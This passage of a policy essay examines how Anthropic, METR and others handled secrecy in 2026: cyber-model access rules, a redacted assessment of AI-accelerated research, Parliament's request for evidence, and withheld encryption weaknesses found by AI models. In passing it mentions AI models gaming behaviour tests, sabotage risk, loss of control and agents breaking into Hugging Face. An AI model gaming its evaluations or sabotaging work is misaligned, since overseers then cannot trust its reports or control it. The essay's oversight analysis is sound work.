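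The criteria needed little secrecy either, as Anthropic showed by publishing them in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who can apply for each level of access and what evidence they need. Individuals such as independent researchers can apply for the lowest level with a government identity document. Firms that carry out authorised attacks to test security need proof such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. The highest level is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. A fraudster can now learn which documents to forge, but Anthropic can check many of them against public registries.

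A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, which helps if the evidence was weak but not if Anthropic applied the rule wrongly. The company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The guide mentions no outside body that could overrule the company. An independent appeal panel could read an applicant's evidence in confidence and publish its reasons without naming the applicant.

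A better reason to keep some recipients' names secret was that thieves who wanted the model could use them to choose whose accounts to attack, and a small water company may be easier to break into than Microsoft. But the public could have judged the choices fairly well from the number of recipients in each country and industry. Anthropic named several industries but gave only the total number of countries, so readers couldn't tell whether most of the new members were in the United States.

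Anthropic could also have announced a date for reviewing the restriction. It promised a public report on results within 90 days and produced the first figures after 45, but it made wider release conditional on first developing safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Setting a condition was sensible because nobody knew how long this would take, but Anthropic also judged whether it had met the condition. A fixed review date would have obliged it to explain regularly why the restriction was still necessary, even if the answer stayed the same.

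### Did others catch up?

In its June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

By 30 April, the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that it was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network, though the network had no active defences. The institute thought that hacking skill was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers will reach this level even if they don't aim for it.

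The restriction still served a purpose after GPT-5.5 arrived, because OpenAI could supervise that model's users. The greater danger was a comparable open-weight model. In July, the AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to five months behind the best closed ones on narrow hacking tasks, but warned that this gap might not hold for the recent jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, tested that month, was well behind the leading American models.

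About five months after Anthropic's announcement, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which was comparable to Mythos Preview but had weak safeguards. Anthropic had correctly forecast the danger, but it arrived slightly sooner than predicted. It is less certain that "many" companies had caught up by December. OpenAI and Zhipu had. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have, but the published scores for their latest open models come from a different test.

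When GLM-5.3 arrived, attackers could download a model similar to Mythos Preview, so it would have been a natural time to reconsider the restriction. Anthropic opened its wider programme about a month later, but by then it had stronger models to protect and the same question arose about restricting those. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

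### The attacks of autumn 2026

Software companies used at least some of the time well. By 22 September they had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October. At the start of November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

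Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The tools work quickly and without pause and cost little to run, though for now they make enough noise that defenders can easily detect them.

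The agency found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. A typical weakness is a forgotten password or access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This may explain why the two November reports sound so different. The surge in newly found software flaws had not yet led to a similar surge in attacks on them, but AI was making old mistakes easier to exploit.

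The rise in attacks is therefore weak evidence against Project Glasswing. The programme aimed to repair hidden flaws in important software, and it couldn't make small companies change their passwords. Restricting Mythos Preview also couldn't stop criminals from using other developers' models. But the absence of new flaws in these attacks doesn't prove that the head start worked, because attackers may have found the old weaknesses easier to exploit.

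Better evidence should become available as the need for secrecy fades. Anthropic has promised to publish much more detail about its findings once users have widely installed the repairs. If Anthropic includes the dates when each flaw was found and repaired, investigators could check whether attackers later tried to exploit the same flaws, and how many systems were still unprotected when they did.

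## An independent report on Anthropic, and Parliament's request for the missing evidence

Unlike a software flaw, which is no longer worth hiding once users have repaired it, evidence about how fast a company is improving its models has no natural date when secrecy can end. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most capable AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published its conclusions on 5 November 2026, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

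If today's models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving governments less time to respond.

### How METR measured the pace

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The company could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

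Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable answer) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. News reports tended to drop these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the type of task or the uncertainty.

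The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. If Anthropic never released a model, METR could date it from the day most employees gained access. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models METR included and how difficult it assumed the tasks were. Other choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggested that this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its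 models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

A rate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress in one. The unreleased models provide a little more evidence. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they rule out an explanation that the public models alone would allow, that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then carried on at its old pace. Brinsa is more cautious, saying that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible, but that Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. The benchmark evidence alone therefore leaves a lot uncertain. METR's judgment that the pace had roughly doubled also rested on evidence that the public can't see.

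### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main one. But the 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. If the various contributions simply add up, then:

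pace without AI's contribution = 1 + (2 − 1) × (1 − 0.8) = 1.2 times the old pace

The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher recalled that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and said that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

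The polls are consistent with the lower figure. Suppose a project takes 24 weeks: 12 of work that AI makes 12 times faster, and 12 of waiting for training runs. With AI, the work takes one week and the waiting still takes 12, so the whole project takes 13 weeks and goes only about 1.8 times faster.

Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have let other researchers interpret it themselves, and they might have noticed something that both METR and Anthropic had missed, though it would not have settled the question.

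### What Anthropic removed

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Under California's law, the company that redacts a passage also writes the note explaining why, whereas here the note came from METR, which had read the passage and had no reason to play down its importance.

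METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Each could help a rival but also bears on a question an outsider might reasonably ask.

| What METR saw but could not describe | What a rival might learn | What outsiders might have judged |
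|---|---|---|
| Intermediate measures | Which internal signs of progress are worth tracking | Whether the speed-up appears in anything besides test scores |
| Algorithmic progress | Where better methods are paying off | How much of the speed-up is due to AI |
| Bottlenecks | Which problems to solve or avoid | Whether the acceleration can continue |
| Forecasts | How strong Anthropic expects its next models to be | How soon governments need to act |

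The missing evidence matters most for questions about the future. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most alarming finding in the assessment, and readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also gave no separate figures for the stages of training.

Anthropic shaped the result by narrowing the investigation as well as by redacting the report. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. Narrowing an investigation in this way leaves a company with less to redact afterwards. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR was free to mention it.

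METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The conflict would matter less if the evidence were published, because readers could check the analysis for bias themselves instead of trusting that the colleague had.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A redacted report can still give readers the right overall message. Anthropic's latest risk report offers a rare chance to test this, because METR read both the public and private versions. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

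In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

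*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches a threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects research progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI plausibly explains the difference. Readers of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below this threshold, perhaps comfortably, when according to the private report it was very close and might have crossed it.

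In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So even if the public wording was all true, it misled readers about how close the company was to that threshold, though not about the immediate danger.

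None of the reasons for secrecy justifies this omission. A statement of uncertainty contains no method that a competitor could copy. Publishing it might have encouraged other developers to invest more in automating research, but they could already read in the public version that AI was making Anthropic significantly faster. A company that publishes which side of a threshold it is on could also publish its estimate and how uncertain it is.

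The correction took 83 days, from the report of 14 August to METR's review of 5 November. That's not long for an outside audit, but if models were improving at twice their earlier rate, they made as much progress in that time as they previously would have in more than five months.

After METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't read the unredacted text. In a filing that week for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The public version of METR's assessment therefore gave an informed reader enough information to anticipate the company's decision,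 which the public version of Anthropic's own report had not done.

### The letters

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted assessment and the basis for the redactions. A week later, White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full text or the omitted information. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess", but gave no date for releasing any of the material.

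The same letter pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for companies to slow down and had since proposed principles for AI legislation. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. To enforce that limit, a legislature would need to measure how fast the process is moving. METR's assessment is an early attempt to do so, but because of the refusal, members of Parliament had no way to check the result they were given to read.

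Byrne replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it privately to a committee. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

That last remark is a little unfair, because a company that sincerely fears a faster race has a safety reason not to help its rivals speed up. But Byrne's main point is strong, because both of White's reasons concern readers who build AI, and a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI. To refuse a confidential copy, Anthropic would have to argue that members or their staff might leak it, or that letting them read it would do too little good to justify that risk.

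How much the missing evidence would help depends on what the committee wants to decide. To decide whether Parliament should require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research, members need only the public version, because even an acceleration of 1.3 times would be worth tracking. To decide whether Britain needs emergency powers within a year, they need the forecasts and the analysis of bottlenecks. If they want to base a law on a threshold of two, the public range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't show whether Anthropic is above or below it, so they would have to take METR's word.

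In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed a blunter method, a congressional subpoena that would legally compel Anthropic to hand over what it knows. Mowshowitz endorses the proposal. He would have liked fewer redactions in the assessment, but accepts them if it could not have been obtained otherwise. A subpoena might produce the missing evidence in this case, but if voluntary access leads directly to compulsory disclosure, other companies may refuse to let evaluators in.

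### Would the details really speed up rivals?

Anthropic gave METR the acceleration reason, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". White gave both that reason and the commercial one, as did Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, in a post on X that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. In these statements, neither White nor McCandlish argued that criminals could use the missing details, so the dispute does not involve the misuse reason.

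METR's findings give some support to the acceleration reason. If Anthropic has learned how to make AI contribute more to research, other developers could copy the technique and use the better models it produced to speed up their work further. Anthropic would lose market share, and competitors that caught up would also put pressure on it to go faster, so the whole industry might have less time for safety work. Details of a bottleneck are the clearest example of information that could have this effect, since knowing how to get past it could save another laboratory months.

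However, a company that cared only about profit would make the same redactions. Secrecy slows competitors without slowing Anthropic, which METR estimated was improving its models at twice its former rate. If acceleration is dangerous whoever does it, withholding methods addresses only the danger from other companies. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down suggests that the worry is sincere, but Anthropic could also benefit from acting on it.

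The acceleration argument is also weaker for some of the missing items than for others. A forecast of Anthropic's next model would interest competitors and investors, but it wouldn't teach another company how to build one. An estimate of total algorithmic progress reveals much less than a breakdown by training stage. Rivals that have seen similar gains in their own laboratories would learn little from either, and Shevlane and Dafoe counted such prior knowledge among the factors that reduce the harm of publishing.

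METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. An evaluator who has read every passage could also label each redaction with the reason that best fits it, such as "method that would help rivals" or "forecast of commercial value", and give the date when the company expects to release the passage. Readers would then know how much of the secrecy was meant to protect them. The dates would be especially useful because details that could speed up a rival in October 2026 may be common knowledge a year later if the field keeps moving at this rate.

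### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) set out the opposing view six weeks before METR's assessment appeared. It is about loss of control, the danger that powerful AI systems act against human wishes and people can't stop them. Much of the policy debate is about who should verify the companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. For instance, the companies report how well models do on tests of their behaviour, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

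She thinks the field first needs much more evidence, and that outside investigators can help produce it. They should work like scientists and aim for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

She gives three arguments. First, evidence transparency would let AI companies learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them and see whether they work. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so they mostly learn from public papers. Second, it would bring in scientists from outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from speed, and so might weigh the risks of moving fast against the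 benefits differently. Third, it would let people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the investigation was rigorous or friendly to the company, so companies can hire friendly evaluators.

The first argument is the least helpful against Anthropic's redactions. Cotra wants companies to copy one another's methods for monitoring models and training them to behave well. The material missing from METR's assessment is about making models more capable, and Anthropic says it wants to prevent others from copying it. Safety and capability methods can overlap, since a technique for training a model more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. But a general case for sharing safety methods doesn't show that a company should publish its research bottlenecks.

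The other two arguments apply more directly. METR's team was not unanimous, so outside scientists could plausibly have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Critical readers can also find flaws, as METR (2026) did in an earlier review of the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. The company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and METR thought the survey too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

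Anthropic reached the right conclusion, but its argument was inadequate. A reader who saw only the conclusion could not have noticed the problem, and might later have trusted the same kind of argument for a wrong conclusion. Evaluators can make similar mistakes, so they also need readers who can catch them.

Cotra concedes that perfect transparency about evidence is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and must accept some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. The assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than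 would be ideal".

### Anthropic's case for deep access

Anthropic's alternative is to show independent evaluators nearly everything and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does.

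Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

The best argument for this arrangement is that publication reveals only what someone thought to publish. An evaluator inside the company can ask follow-up questions, notice that two employees disagree, or learn about an unannounced model. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the scheme, adds that evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow decisions about how to use it. METR's work supports this argument. Without scores for unreleased models, METR would have had weaker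 evidence that the pace had changed, and without the private risk report, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how cautiously the company had worded the public one.

METR also faces a trade-off between access and publication. If it insisted on publishing everything it read, Anthropic would show it less. Audrey Tang made a similar trade in Taiwan's government, publishing every meeting and giving up access to state secrets. This worked because Tang's policies rarely depended on secret information, but someone whose job is to find out what a company is hiding could not give up access to its secrets.

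A company can offer both deep access and publication, though. Access determines what the evaluator learns, but others can check it only if the material is published. Anthropic could have released half of the redacted material and still given METR the same access. The October announcement is a good argument against publishing everything, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic needed to remove in November.

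An evaluator's findings are also less credible if the evaluator depends on the company it assesses. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, and METR took no money for the assessment. The partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Accenture may do excellent work, but an investment that large gives it a reason to avoid conclusions that would end the partnership. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

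Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. It is sensible to ask for repeatability when the evidence is secret. If a second team read the same material and made its own estimate before seeing METR's, agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than one team's estimate alone. The public would still be relying on people to whom Anthropic had given access.

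### METR's earlier dealings with redactions

In October 2025, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. It found the redactions justified on balance. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March, its staff again read the full text and judged the redactions by four criteria, starting with their scope.

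This kind of review can miss evidence that the company never put in the report. The February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which it only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR didn't examine whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

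In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had removed further information important to the report's conclusions.

The written terms of a review have been a poor guide to how much Anthropic removes from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written in October 2026 under an older agreement that let the company redact any part of the review or block it altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR was free to publish the main conclusions of its November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. This is probably because the November assessment drew on internal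 data about how Anthropic builds its models, while the October review evaluated the argument of a single document.

METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives it a reason to choose its objections carefully, and readers can't see the ones it decided not to make. Starting in 2028, an auditor under the Illinois law will have a legal right to read what a company redacts from its published safety documents, whereas METR can read Anthropic's internal data only as long as the company keeps inviting it back.

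## Withholding the encryption weaknesses found in 2026

The evidence that Anthropic kept from Parliament might have helped its competitors, but the company never argued that criminals could use it. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. Criminals and spies would very much like to know about these weaknesses. Security researchers usually handle dangerous flaws through coordinated disclosure, which assumes that somebody can repair the flaw.

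### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a mistake in a program that runs websites, and the mistake would let a stranger read customers' passwords.

1. She reports it privately to the program's developers, with enough detail for them to reproduce it.
2. The developers write a repair and test it.
3. A deadline, often 90 days after the report, discourages them from putting the work off. If they miss it, she may publish anyway.
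4. The developers release the repair, and she publishes the details, either at once or after users have had time to install it.

The alternative is full disclosure, in which the researcher tells everyone immediately and attackers can exploit the flaw before a repair exists. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports that security researchers widely favour both steps of coordinated disclosure. They support reporting the flaw privately first because this allows a repair, and publishing it later because everyone affected should know. Publication also teaches other programmers to avoid the same mistake.

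### Why a mathematical weakness is different

Encryption relies on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the two main methods on the web, depends on how hard it is to split a huge number into its prime factors. The other depends on a problem about elliptic curves, which are curves defined by a type of equation. If someone finds a shortcut to one of these problems, every program that uses the method is weaker, even if its programmers made no mistakes.

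The researcher therefore has no single developer to tell. Browser makers, banks, phone companies and the firms that certify websites' identities would all have to replace the method, and there are too many of them to keep a secret.

Replacement also takes years. Governments and companies had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attack by a future quantum computer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 changed the US government's deadline for completing the move from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set itself a target of 2029. Some equipment can't be updated at all. Proofs of identity are especially slow to replace, because a browser that still accepts the old kind of certificate can accept a forged one, even if the real website has switched.

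Finally, a repair doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's records should stay private for ten years, and that the hospital will switch to a new method two years from now. A spy is recording its traffic and learns how to decrypt it in year four. For any record sent before the switch:

years exposed = year sent + 10 − 4

A record sent today is exposed for six years, and one sent just before the switch for eight. If secrecy about the weakness delays the spy until year eight, those periods fall to two and four years. So secrecy can do a lot of good even if it eventually fails, but it has to last for years rather than the weeks usually needed for an ordinary software flaw.

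### The announcements of 2 to 5 December

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and also breaks other people's encryption, told the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use (notice quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It called these discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

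The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies issued a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The two notices can both be true, though they sounded contradictory. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) suggested that an attack might already be possible but too expensive for most organisations to afford. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, backed the call to switch. None of these announcements named the affected methods.

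Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed the discovery. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the agency's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. This corroboration is useful but not fully independent, because the agency had learned of the discovery from the NSA.

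On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In their joint statement, published on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), they said each had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner.

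They left out which algorithms were affected, how an attack would work and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said they had told the US government "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. They had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The statement doesn't mention other governments.

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and the currency's price fell from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to about $43,200 by Saturday afternoon. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) adds that the price jumped by about $1,400 within three minutes of the joint statement and then fell back. The statement didn't say whether bitcoin's mathematics was affected, so traders had no good way to interpret it.

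### What readers worked out within a day

Valsorda published his analysis on the day of the NSA's notice. The agency had told operators to look for a list of unapproved methods. The list included elliptic curves other than two large ones, but not RSA. The agency accepted RSA and the larger curve P-384 as temporary substitutes. Valsorda inferred that the popular 256-bit curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than believed. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers.

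Others thought the list was weaker evidence. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations a decade earlier. Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026) explained that the agency usually recommends only one method of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is unsafe.

More hints followed on 3 December. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he didn't know the details. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, and encouraged websites to replace their own. Google didn't say that anyone had broken the curve. The joint statement published two days later didn't name an algorithm, but by then most specialists thought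 P-256 was the most likely candidate.

They still didn't know how bad the weakness was. Schneier reminded readers that cryptographers call a method broken when an attack beats the expected difficulty, even if nobody could carry it out. The best known attack on P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. Here is how long different attacks would take on an imaginary machine that performs a billion billion steps a second:

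| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | Two weeks |
| 2^64 | 18 seconds |

A cryptographer would call the method broken in each of the last three rows. A bank could plan a careful replacement in the second row, but would be in serious trouble in the fourth. The official reassurances suggest that the situation is not as bad as the fourth row, but officials have not said which of the other rows is closest.

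### Would saying less or more have done less harm?

The announcements were an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Every intelligence agency and criminal group could learn from them that AI models had found weaknesses, and that these lay in the mathematics rather than in software. The groups best able to act on such a hint are states with good mathematicians, capable AI models and large stores of recorded traffic.

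The agencies could have tightened the deadlines without mentioning AI. They already had a public reason to hurry, the threat from quantum computers, and new purchases for national security systems had to meet the post-quantum standards from 1 January anyway. But many organisations had heard warnings about quantum computers for years without acting. Leaving out AI would also have hidden the agencies' main reason from the people who had to pay for the work, which would have been close to what Pozen calls a deep secret.

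Secrecy probably wouldn't have lasted either. On 30 November, two days before the notices, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. Chen reportedly feared a discovery that could "melt the internet". According to int08h, the article listed the fields to avoid, including the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves.

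Saying too little in public also caused confusion. Garrett notes that some readers took the NSA's notice to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026) points out in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

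By coincidence, Anthropic had published research on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Otto's article added to the confusion by presenting the NSA's push as a result of that research, as if the new standards were the ones in danger. A manager who believed this might have put off the switch that the NSA was recommending. The joint statement corrected the mistake three days later.

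In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) worries most that organisations will panic and replace their encryption in a hurry, which costs more and may take down important systems. People who knew the facts could have calmed them, but he understands that those people are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke.

Naming the affected algorithms and roughly estimating the resources needed for the attack would probably have done less harm than the partial announcement. Organisations would have known what to replace first and how fast. The main argument against it is that confirmation would help attackers. Without it, a state that only suspects P-256 might spend months on the wrong problem. This argument is weaker if the specialists guessed correctly, because any serious attacker would start with their guess. If they guessed wrong,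 withholding the details still protects the algorithms that are actually affected, but it also leaves defenders replacing the wrong ones.

### Cryptography's own case for openness

Cryptographers have argued against this kind of secrecy since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used". In modern systems, only the key has to be secret, and users can change it.

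*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* accepts that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but argues against relying on secrecy. Designers become overconfident, fewer people look for faults, and a fault exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack. By this standard, any system that still uses a badly weakened algorithm now relies on obscurity, because it is safe only while attackers don't know the mathematics behind the weakness.

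But Kerckhoffs's principle is advice on how to design a system, and it doesn't settle what to do after finding a fault in one that billions of people already use. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* itself favors gradual disclosure over immediate publication. The tradition therefore supports keeping such faults secret for as short a time as possible, and gives good reason to expect that they won't stay secret for long.

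*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the joint statement, argued that people should trust an encryption method only after many outsiders have tried and failed to break it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that new attacks should be welcome because they show people what to strengthen. She supported responsible disclosure when defenders need time, but distinguished caution in publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She also doubted that a few laboratories or one country could contain mathematical ideas. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article declares.

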